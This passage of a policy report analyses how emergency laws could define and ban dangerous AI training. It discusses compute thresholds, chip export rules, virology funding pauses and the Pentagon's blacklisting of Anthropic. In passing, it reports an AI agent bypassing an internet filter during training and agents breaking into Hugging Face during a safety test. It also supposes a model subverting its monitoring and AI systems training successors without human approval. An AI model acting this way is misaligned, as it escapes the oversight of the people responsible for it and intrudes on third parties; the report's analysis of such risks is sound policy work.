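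Miotti's claim is partly right because the standing duties apply to data centres used for training as well as those that serve the public. If a data centre's owner had refused to install shutdown equipment, officials could close the premises or turn off the systems, which would end the training run. But the legal reason would be the missing equipment, so a data centre that had installed everything and attended every exercise could keep hosting the run.

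H.R. 9917 would not cover a developer with no product, because it would have neither customers nor revenue. An established company that trained a second model in secret is a harder case. It would be a covered entity because of its public products, and training is not obviously "structured testing". The Secretary might have grounds for an order if the new model subverted its monitoring during training. The nearest real example is OpenAI's incident of 20 September 2026, in which an agent bypassed an internet filter during training. But the bill would not let anyone stop the run before something went wrong, however dangerous the plan.

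The minister could give a Part 4 direction to the data centre's owner, but would have to connect the training run with a threat to national security and to the networks the bill protects. Canada's Section 17 would have covered the run only if training a system counts as "using" it, which seems a strained reading of the word.

ControlAI's draft is the only one of the five that clearly covers the secret training run. Its ban would apply from the first day, whether or not the model ever had a user, and its customer register would give officials records to search. The register works best when the developer rents its chips, as in this example, because the data centre's owner would have to record the customer. A company that trained on its own machines might not appear on any register.

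The other drafts leave this gap partly because they require evidence of an incident before a minister can act. This requirement sensibly protects ordinary research, but it also prevents the government from intervening while a dangerous model is still in training. To cover a secret training run, a drafter would need to replace the incident with another trigger, such as the size of the run or the developer's refusal to explain it.

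Officials would also need to know which data centres to watch. They could use the definition in a Senate bill from the 2023–24 U.S. Congress, which covers any site with a theoretical maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations a second. Reaching that capacity takes between 50,000 and 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. The secret run in this example uses 20,000, so its data centre would be too small to meet the definition.

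## How can the banned class be defined?

The Senate bill's definition would miss the secret training run, but a lower threshold would cover many data centres that do nothing dangerous. Any definition of a banned class risks both mistakes, because officials can't directly measure what they want to stop, such as a threat to the public, and have to base the ban on something measurable instead.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, takes two terms from the philosopher Frederick Schauer. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers harmless conduct, and under-inclusive if it leaves out harmful conduct. A 55 mph speed limit is both, since some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 40. But police can enforce it far more consistently than an order to "drive safely".

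Drafters of an AI ban have four main ways to draw the line.

| What the ban refers to | Example | Covers wrongly | Misses | When a developer can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware performance | Exporting chips above a stated speed | Fast chips for games or medical research | Large numbers of slower chips | Before the sale |
| Training compute | Training runs above 10^26 operations | Very large models with harmless uses | Dangerous models that need less computing | Before the run |
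| Measured capability | Releasing a model that helps novices make biological weapons | Models that add nothing to what people can already get | Abilities that the tests fail to find | After training |
| Type of activity | Letting AI systems train their successors without human direction | Routine automation | The same work under another description | Before starting, if the wording is clear |

### Chips designed to stay under the limit

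Total processing performance is an attractive measure because anyone can calculate it from a chip's published specifications. Nvidia's A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is above the American threshold of 4,800.

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. About a month later, Nvidia confirmed that it was offering China the A800, a version of the A100 with the same processing speed but a connection to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. A slower connection hampers training, because thousands of chips have to keep sending one another results, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so the chips communicate less.

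The 2023 revision dropped the link-speed test, as National Law Review explains, so the A800's score of 4,992 was enough to bring it under the export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) also introduced "performance density", a chip's total processing performance divided by its area in square millimetres. Without this test, a buyer could have replaced each banned chip with several smaller ones that together were just as powerful.

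Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 2,368. Dividing that score by the chip's area, about 814 square millimetres, gives a density of about 2.9. The table compares the H20 with each test in the 2023 rule.

| Tier | Total processing performance | Performance density | Why the H20 escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful chips | 4,800 or more | Any | Less than half the limit |
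| Most powerful chips | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Density too low |
| Less powerful chips | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Score 32 points too low |
| Less powerful chips | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 | Density too low |

Nvidia had in effect taken a large chip and switched off much of its processing power, which kept both numbers down. It left the memory alone because the rule didn't limit memory speed. The H20 reads from memory faster than the H100, and memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model. The Bureau had designed its definition around training, but the H20 was most useful for running finished models. The April 2025 letter on the H20 therefore also covered any chip that matched its memory speed or its link speed, a measure the Bureau had dropped in 2023.

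Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". In practice, her department took a year to control the A800, and it took another 18 months to control the H20, under the next administration.

The rule was also too broad. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, scores about 5,285, so exporting it to China required a licence, and Nvidia made a slower version for players there. The Bureau exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if they score below 4,800.

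A vaguer definition would have been harder to design around, but the 2022 rule shows that vagueness also makes compliance harder. Companies complained that they could calculate a chip's score in several ways, and the Bureau agreed that its instructions had been inadequate. The rule also covered anything elsewhere on the control list that matched the performance of the named chips. Exporters called this provision unworkable, and the Bureau replaced it with nine specific entries. One commenter warned that firms without specialist staff would "over-comply" and give up lawful trade.

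Even a clear numerical limit goes out of date. In 1991 the United States defined a supercomputer, for export purposes, as a machine with a theoretical speed of more than 195 million operations a second. As ordinary computers improved, officials raised the limit six times, to 85 billion by the end of 2000, more than 400 times the original figure. By then people could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could work. The government nevertheless kept this measure until 2006. The density test of 2023 deals with one form of the same problem, but a buyer can still link thousands of H20s.

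### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

A limit on training compute becomes less effective as better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of five to 14 months.

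The table shows how this affects a model that takes 10^26 operations today. The row for sixfold progress uses a rate slightly above the top of Epoch's range. The costs are again based on an H100 at $2 an hour running at 40% of its top speed.

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after one year | After two years | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 | $140 million |
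| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | $43 million |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | $16 million |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | $4 million |

Chips also get cheaper, so the actual cost would probably fall faster. The price of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*. Better algorithms and cheaper computing together cut the price nearly fourfold a year.

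These estimates may not apply to every developer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements in small experiments and could explain only a small part of the total gain. They concluded that most of the gain depends on scale, because newer methods save far more computing in very large training runs than in small ones. If so, a developer working far below the threshold would catch up more slowly than the table suggests.

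Other techniques make the threshold less reliable than the table suggests. Davidson and colleagues (2023) surveyed ways to improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use software tools. Most of them raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Developers can also combine models. *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, from the American law firm Fenwick, describes six open models that together beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on a test of following instructions, although each was trained with less than 10^26 operations. This is limited evidence, since GPT-4o itself was probably trained with less than that and the test didn't measure anything dangerous.

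Developers keep using more compute, so a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models. The EU AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10^25 operations. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that dozens of models would probably pass that threshold within months. A single number can therefore cover too many harmless models while missing dangerous new ones.

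California's legislators tried to correct each mistake in turn when they drafted SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the drafts. The May version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, plus any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The addition would have covered newer models that reached the same performance with less compute. The final version removed it and instead excluded models that cost less than $100 million to train, to avoid covering cheap, ordinary ones. A developer who found a way to train a dangerous model for $16 million would therefore have been exempt.

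Another option is to limit "effective compute", which *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) discusses as a way to account for better algorithms. A regulator would multiply the number of operations by the method's efficiency. But companies keep their best methods secret, and researchers disagree about how much compute even the published ones save.

An emergency order has an advantage here because it lasts only a short time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by only about 8% over 28 days. If they become six times as efficient, it falls by about 13%. A threshold that was sensible on the first day would therefore still be fairly sensible on the last. The danger comes from renewing the order repeatedly without updating the threshold, or from copying an old threshold out of a statute.

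Most existing compute thresholds were also set for a different purpose, which is to decide which developers have to report to the government or test their models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends treating them as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. If a ban used the same threshold, a harmless developer just above it would have to stop work instead of filling in forms. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* adds that developers may design their training to stay below the threshold without making their models any safer. Cohere builds AI models and has an interest in looser rules, but Nvidia's chips show that the concern is reasonable.

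### Defining the class by what a model can do

A ban based on capability would cover a dangerous model however efficiently its developer trained it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI took this approach in its main definition, which covered large general-purpose models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk, such as making it substantially easier for non-experts to create biological weapons. The definition applied to the underlying model, so developers couldn't avoid it by adding safeguards.

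A capability test can be run only once the model exists, so it suits a ban on releasing weights or offering a service much better than a ban on training. If the minister is worried that a model might escape human control during training, the test comes too late.

Tests can also miss abilities. A model may fail at a task because the testers prompted it badly or gave it the wrong tools, and someone else may succeed with it a month later. A minister could allow for this by banning models at a lower test score, but the ban would then cover more models that are harmless.

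The suspension of Fable 5 shows how hard it is to choose the capability threshold for a ban. If Anthropic's tests were right, a ban on any model able to find the same security flaws would also have covered several weaker models. Defenders use such models to find and repair flaws. A better definition would cover a model only if it gave an attacker substantially more help than what is already available. The minister would then need up-to-date tests of many models, including foreign ones.

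*Legal Considerations* describes another way to define the class, by how little regulators know about it. American chemicals law similarly treats any substance missing from an official list as new, and companies need permission to make it. A government could forbid the release of any model above a certain size until an approved laboratory had tested it. Models would leave the banned class as officials came to understand them. This amounts to a temporary licensing system, so it would work only if the laboratory had enough staff.

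### Two attempts to stop a kind of virology

Of the four approaches, defining a class by activity comes closest to describing the danger itself. The US government has used this approach twice against "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give a virus or other organism new or stronger abilities, often to learn how it might evolve in nature. Both measures withdrew public money without making the research illegal, so they are good evidence about how to word a ban but offer little about how it would be enforced.

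The White House announced the first pause on 17 October 2014, after mishaps with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. A guide from the US health department (HHS), *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014), excluded computer modelling, work on isolated genes and most monitoring of natural viruses. Officials would decide unclear cases one by one. The head of a funding agency could also exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

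The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, first identified 18 projects and asked the scientists in charge whether the pause applied to them. Even this fairly narrow definition covered some work that the drafters probably did not want to stop. GBH's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reported that the pause delayed efforts to develop a small laboratory animal for studying MERS. Researchers need such animals to test treatments, but adapting the virus to infect them can make it more harmful in mammals.

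The pause stopped 21 projects, 10 of which later received money through exemptions, NIH director Francis Collins said in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Officials had planned for the pause to last 12 months, but it lasted 38, until 19 December 2017.

Yoshihiro Kawaoka, a virologist whose bird-flu work had helped start the controversy, said in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that his team had continued by studying the relevant mutations without live virus. Like Nvidia, he had changed his work to stay outside the definition, but his change also removed much of the danger, because the definition covered what made the experiments dangerous, a live virus with new abilities.

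#### The order of May 2025

President Trump's order of 5 May 2025 covered "dangerous gain-of-function research" on a much wider range of organisms. The NIH (2025) told researchers in June that it would accept no requests for exceptions and gave institutions until 30 June to check their own projects.

Staff at the NIH's infectious-disease institute listed the projects that might meet the definition, then removed those they judged harmless. According to an NIH statement in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, the agency's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, called this inappropriate and ordered a pause of the full list. In practice, this widened the banned class from dangerous research to all the research that staff had listed as possibly dangerous.

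The NIH suspended more than 40 grants. The Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 on tuberculosis. A letter from Memoli flagged another 172 grants for possible suspension. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic. The American Society for Microbiology protested that the work already received close scrutiny and that stopping it left the country more exposed to disease (ASM). The society's members depend on such grants, but the number of tuberculosis projects supports its complaint.

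In July 2026 the government replaced its earlier policies with one that bans funding for seven kinds of research, regardless of the organism. The ban covers research that has a "substantial risk" of producing a listed outcome and could have "significant negative societal consequences", according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. An independent body reviews projects that the ban might cover. The Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that the 40 projects stopped in 2025 remain suspended.

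Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, told the same outlet that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to frighten people away from all research on infectious disease. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson defends the broad wording in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, arguing that no list can anticipate everything biologists might do and that case-by-case review can deal with the rest.

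He is right about lists, because the 2014 definition named three viruses, and a scientist could have made a fourth more dangerous without losing funding. But a broad definition needs reviewers who can quickly release the harmless projects, and in 2025 the NIH overruled the staff who tried to do that. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective criteria for deciding what counts, which suggests that the policy has too few.

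A ban on AI systems that train their successors would raise the same problem. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, and they supervise some steps closely and others hardly at all. If the ban covered anything that "could contribute" to automated AI research, it might include the tools most programmers use. If it covered only systems that work with no human involvement, a company could avoid it by adding a token human step, such as having an employee press a button.

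### What courts do with vague or overbroad rules

Under the American Constitution, courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. Human rights law in Britain similarly requires an offence to be defined clearly enough for people to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, which acts it covers. Mark and Scher expect that how specific an American AI restriction is will decide whether courts strike it down or leave it in force long enough to reduce the risk.

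A vague law can cause harm even if courts don't strike it down. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to use a computer "without authorization". Read literally, this made it a crime to share a password with a partner or check social media at work. Before courts narrowed the meaning, prosecutors charged several people with breaking a website's terms or an employer's rules. One appeals court warned that widespread but rarely prosecuted crimes "invite arbitrary and discriminatory enforcement". A minister could similarly use a vague AI ban to prosecute only the companies that had displeased the government.

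A legal definition can fail by being too broad or too specific. Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011, but its definition also covered new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature repealed the law and wrote a more detailed definition. In 1992 Congress required makers of digital music recorders to pay royalties, but excluded copies made from computer hard drives. Six years later a court found that an early MP3 player fell outside the law because it copied its music from a computer.

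American agencies also have less freedom to settle unclear definitions than they once did. In 2010 the Energy Department decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to three horsepower, and manufacturers sued because they thought anything above one horsepower was too big. The department won because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. Congress can largely avoid the problem by explicitly authorizing a named agency in the statute to define the class and later change the definition.

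### Exemptions, quick licences and updates

Exemptions are the simplest way to fix an overbroad ban, and the 2014 exclusions for modelling and isolated genes probably spared a good deal of harmless work. But people can exploit exemptions. When the government ended the virology pause in 2017, it required reviews for the riskiest experiments but exempted monitoring of natural viruses. Tom Inglesby, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told CIDRAP that labelling a project as monitoring did not make a new strain any safer. Lipsitch objected to a separate requirement that scientists show no safer method could answer their question. He said they could always meet it by choosing a question so narrow that only the dangerous experiment would answer it.

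An exemption for "AI safety research" would be easy to claim, because most developers could describe some of their work that way. It could also cover dangerous work, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. A drafter could limit the exemption to tests on machines with no outside connection.

A quick licence lets officials correct mistakes that the drafters didn't foresee. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security created one for less powerful AI chips and for fast gaming chips. Exporters notified the Bureau before shipping to China, several departments reviewed each notice, and the exporter had an answer within 25 days. That would be much too slow for a ban that lasts only 28 days. An emergency licence would need a deadline of a few days and a rule about what happens if officials miss it. If late applications were approved automatically, a flood of applications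 could defeat the ban, but if they were refused automatically, an understaffed office could close harmless laboratories without examining them.

An expert body can keep the numbers up to date, but having the power to do so doesn't ensure that it will. By April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, the European Commission had not committed to changing the EU's compute threshold, although experts and member governments had urged it to. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that California's frontier model law, SB 53, requires a yearly reassessment. But efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, so the number would still be badly out of date by each review. An emergency statute could instead forbid ministers to renew an order until the expert body had published a new assessment of the definition.

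*The Governance Misspecification Problem* also recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, so that judges can interpret unclear words according to that purpose. A stated purpose helps officials decide on exemptions or updates. It is riskier in a criminal ban, because a developer who stayed below a clear numerical threshold might still be charged with defeating the ban's purpose.

### A sample definition

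The following draft defines the banned class by both training compute and type of activity. The minister wants to stop AI systems from building more powerful successors without human control.

> For 28 days, nobody may carry out a training run that meets both of these conditions: (a) the run uses more than 10^25 operations, including those used to train any earlier model whose weights it starts from; and (b) an AI system chooses changes to the training method, data or goals, and puts them into effect before a person has approved them. The ban does not apply to a run that the expert body has licensed. The body must decide each application within three working days. The minister may not renew this order until the body has published a new assessment of both conditions.

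The first condition counts earlier training so that a developer can't avoid the ban by splitting one large run into several small ones, but this makes the ban too broad. A hospital that adapts a large open-weight model to read scans would exceed 10^25 operations as soon as it started, even if its own work took one afternoon on a few chips. If the hospital used software to choose its training settings automatically, as many engineers do, it might also meet the second condition. The final version of SB 1047 dealt with this problem by setting a separate compute threshold for adapting an existing model, and a minister could do the same.

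The first condition also misses distillation, because it doesn't count the operations used to build the stronger model. Counting them would fix this in principle, but AI models now write a lot of the text on the internet, so many developers could not tell which models' operations to add.

The second condition depends on what counts as approval. An engineer could approve a thousand changes an hour without reading them. The minister could require the engineer to understand each change, but a court might find that too vague for a criminal offence. A limit on the number of changes one person may approve in a day would be clearer, though any figure would be a guess. Officials would also need the developer's own records to check this condition, whereas they can estimate the number of operations from which chips were used and for how long.

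The draft would not cover the secret training run described in the previous section if people directed it. That run uses about 7 × 10^25 operations, seven times the limit, but it would meet only the first condition. Removing the second condition would ban it and every other training run of that size in the country.

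## What stops such a power from being used arbitrarily?

A careful definition limits what a minister can ban, but not the minister's reasons for banning it. A minister could punish a critic by banning a technique that only one outspoken company uses. A minister could also help a friendly firm, while appearing neutral, by setting a threshold just above that firm's model and just below its rival's. Officials could offer to lift a ban in return for something unrelated, as the US government did when it asked for a share of Nvidia's H20 revenue. Or a minister could keep renewing an order because lifting it is politically risky and the minister loses nothing by keeping it.

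Each of these orders might look like an honest one on paper, because it would cite a danger, describe the class of activity it bans and carry the right signature. Safeguards therefore have to expose a bad motive or limit the damage the order can do.

### Can legislatures and courts check an emergency?

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of September 2001, the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed preventing endless renewal of emergency powers by requiring larger and larger majorities to extend them. The president could act alone for a week or two until Congress could vote. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two months. Another two months would require 60% of the votes, the next two 70%, and every later extension 80%. After about six months, a little over a fifth of the members could therefore end the emergency by voting against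 renewal. Ackerman would also give opposition members a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, so that the people with most reason to doubt the government would see its evidence.

Fear fades over time, which helps Ackerman's scheme. In October 2001, the House of Representatives passed the Patriot Act, a broad surveillance law, by 357 votes to 66, or 84%, enough to meet even his highest threshold. In December 2005, the House voted to renew parts of the law by 251 to 174, or 59%.

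But a fixed percentage is easier to reach in some legislatures than in others. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in 2024, so it could reach 60% without any opposition votes. Ministers would have needed votes from outside their party only at the 70% stage.

A strict emergency procedure does little to restrain ministers who have an easier one available. Under South Africa's constitution, a state of emergency lasts 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, by a simple majority the first time and by 60% after that. The government faced none of these votes during the pandemic because it declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, which let a minister extend it month by month for more than two years. British ministers similarly used public health law for the lockdowns instead of the Civil Contingencies Act.

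Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, also American law professors, doubt that legislatures and courts can check the executive well in an emergency. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), they argue that judges and legislators know less than the executive and act more slowly, so their interference is likely to make policy worse. Judges have usually deferred to the executive in emergencies, and Posner and Vermeule think they were right to. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they add that elections and public opinion restrain presidents more than statutes do.

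The Supreme Court has usually deferred to presidents on emergencies and national security. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, lists decisions that accepted Lincoln's blockade of Southern ports, the internment of Japanese Americans and Trump's travel bans. He counts the 1952 ruling against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, and two rulings on detention after 2001, as exceptions. He also expects AI to weaken the natural limit on emergencies, which is that wars and crises end. The threat of AI-run attacks might never end, and the president's own AI systems might assess it.

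David Cole, replying to Posner and Vermeule in *No Reason to Believe* (2008), worries that emergency measures tend to fall on foreigners and unpopular minorities, whom voters have little reason to protect. This concern applies less to a ban that hits OpenAI, which can afford lobbyists, than to one that hits a foreign graduate student. Richard Pildes, in *Law and the President* (2012), argues that public opinion and law are connected, since a president who is seen to break the law suffers politically.

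Neither reply removes the executive's advantage in information, but a statute can reduce it by requiring a minister to hand over the evidence by a fixed date. The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic gives some idea of what happens when judges get to read that evidence.

### How the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic

The dispute began over a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in late 2025 the Pentagon told the company to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow the models to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

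The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that on 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

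An order with no legal basis can do a good deal of harm before anyone tests it in court. On 27 February President Trump used a social media post to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed Hegseth's order to contractors. It still hadn't withdrawn the order six months later, and in the meantime several law firms had suggested that defence contractors reconsider their relationship with Anthropic.

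The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two statutes that let the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Anthropic (2026) says in its appeal brief that it did not receive one of the written determinations until 19 March. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the company had to sue in two places because one of the statutes sends challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

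The courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the orders before her on 26 March, 27 days after the posts. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation, though it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and promised to work quickly (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). In June the Pentagon reviewed its own designation and upheld it (Miller, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*, 2026).

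Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, was for Anthropic. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, two to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's critical account, describe the majority's reasoning. The table compares the two decisions.

| Issue | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
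|---|---|---|
| Kind of danger | The statute concerns sabotage by an "adversary", which Anthropic was not | The other statute covers anyone able to "manipulate" the software, with or without malice |
| Evidence | A four-page memo that misunderstood the technology | "Ample support", including tasks that Claude had refused |
| Less drastic measures | No record that officials considered any | The secretary could conclude that none was reasonably available |
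| Urgency and notice | No urgency shown, so Anthropic should have had a chance to reply first | War with Iran was days away, and a chance to reply afterwards was enough |
| Motive | Punishment for public criticism | Failed negotiations over a contract term |

The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable point about reliability, since an army could discover a contractual restriction in the middle of a battle. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that backs the Pentagon, Thayer (2026) says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. The appeals judges similarly worried that a defence system running on Claude might "fail to engage".

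This explains why the Pentagon might stop buying Claude, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but not why Hegseth tried to make every military contractor cut all ties with Anthropic, including those whose work had nothing to do with defence systems. The government's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the things that had raised the risk. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memo told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. At least for the wider orders, Lin's account of the motive fits these facts better than an explanation based on contract terms alone.

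There is less evidence of favouritism towards a rival. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, but the court record doesn't show that anyone blacklisted Anthropic to benefit OpenAI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether that label could also apply to a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is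 likely because the court has reversed pro-government decisions in three major cases since 2018. The designation has stayed in force in the meantime.

### Evidence, advice and written reasons

An evidential test sets how sure a minister must be, and of what. A minister who must have "reasonable grounds to believe" something has to show a court those grounds, while one who merely "considers" it true has to show very little. The British government chose the weaker wording for its new power over technology suppliers in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the House of Lords' *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), the minister need only consider that a national security risk "arises or could arise".

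Even strong legal wording can fail to restrain officials in a crisis. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1941), a wartime case about detention without trial, Britain's highest court read "reasonable cause to believe" as requiring only that the Home Secretary thought he had reasonable cause. Later judges rejected that reading, but too late to help the detainees. Requiring evidence delays an order by perhaps a few hours, since officials should have collected it anyway.

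Independent technical advice would have helped in the Anthropic case. The Pentagon claimed in its memo that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found undisputed evidence that it couldn't. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't access it, see what users type or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before use. Any engineer who knew the installation could have corrected the mistake in a day, but the government dropped the claim only in court, months after acting on it.

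Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote that memo. However expert his advice was, it wasn't independent, because he was losing an argument with the company it targeted. The Pentagon's own regulations call for a risk assessment by a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

In Britain, the minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, would inform any decision to give a national security direction (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate*, 2026). GCHQ has the skills but answers to ministers, and its advice would normally be secret. A better arrangement would give a body outside the department two days to publish an opinion. This would cause no delay if the order took effect on signature. Ministers could still ignore the opinion, just as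 officials overruled the virology reviewers in 2025.

Written reasons stop a government from inventing a better explanation later. In the Anthropic case, Michael's memo was dated 2 March, three days after the posts it was supposed to justify. In court the government also relied on a leaked message in which Anthropic's chief executive criticised the Pentagon, but it was not published until 4 March, the day after the designation. Lin could reject that argument because the law tied the government to the reasons it had when it made the designation.

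### Who would see a secret direction?

Britain's cybersecurity bill would often let ministers withhold their reasons for issuing a direction. In the committee debate of 10 February 2026, the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer complained that the bill gave the Secretary of State wide discretion to issue directions without explaining them or consulting those affected. He suggested that ministers should have to report each use of the power to the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate*).

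Spencer also asked Narayan to confirm that somebody in Parliament would be able to scrutinise even redacted directions, and Narayan answered "Yes". Nine days later he wrote to the committee that ministers would normally give Parliament copies. Where national security prevented this, other options "could be used", such as letting members read directions in a private room or briefing individual shadow ministers. On 24 February Spencer objected in a point of order that "will" and "could" mean different things.

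He was right to press the point, because under the letter the minister who issues an order would also decide whether anyone checks it and whom to brief. Requiring the minister to inform a named committee would remove that choice without making anything sensitive public. It would also cause very little delay, because the committee could receive the papers after the direction had taken effect.

The government's later amendments would require some transparency about the new directions on suppliers. Ministers would have to publish a notice summarising each direction and giving their reasons, and report to Parliament each year. But they could leave out anything they thought would harm national security. The annual report would give the number of directions and the kinds of service affected, but not the reasons for them. Ministers could also forbid a company to reveal that it had received a direction,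 if they considered this necessary and proportionate.

A class-wide ban is easier to scrutinise in one respect, because ministers have to make public what it forbids before people can obey it. Even if the evidence stayed secret, outsiders could read the order, test its definition against models they know and work out which companies it helps or hurts.

### Was there a less drastic option?

To pass a proportionality test, a measure must pursue an important aim, help achieve it, go no further than necessary, and do less harm than good. For an AI ban, the requirement to go no further than necessary is probably the most useful, because a minister who wants to stop the release of a model would have to explain why delaying it for a week, or disabling one ability, wouldn't be enough.

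A requirement to consider less intrusive measures is weak if officials can satisfy it by repeating the statute's wording. The law behind one of the Anthropic designations required a written finding that such measures weren't reasonably available. Hegseth made that finding in his letter, in almost exactly the statute's language, but neither the memo nor his letters to Congress named any alternative. An obvious one was to move to another supplier, which Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon do.

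In a British example from finance, the Treasury ordered the country's whole financial sector in October 2009 to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank it linked to nuclear proliferation. The Supreme Court overturned the order in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013) because the Treasury hadn't justified singling out this bank when other Iranian banks posed much the same risk, and had given it no chance to reply beforehand. The Court found the order arbitrary without having to find that anyone in the Treasury had a bad motive. But the ruling came more than three and a half years after the order.

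A statute could make the test harder to evade by requiring each order to list the alternatives ministers rejected. Preparing the list might take half a day, or less if officials had already drawn up options for likely emergencies.

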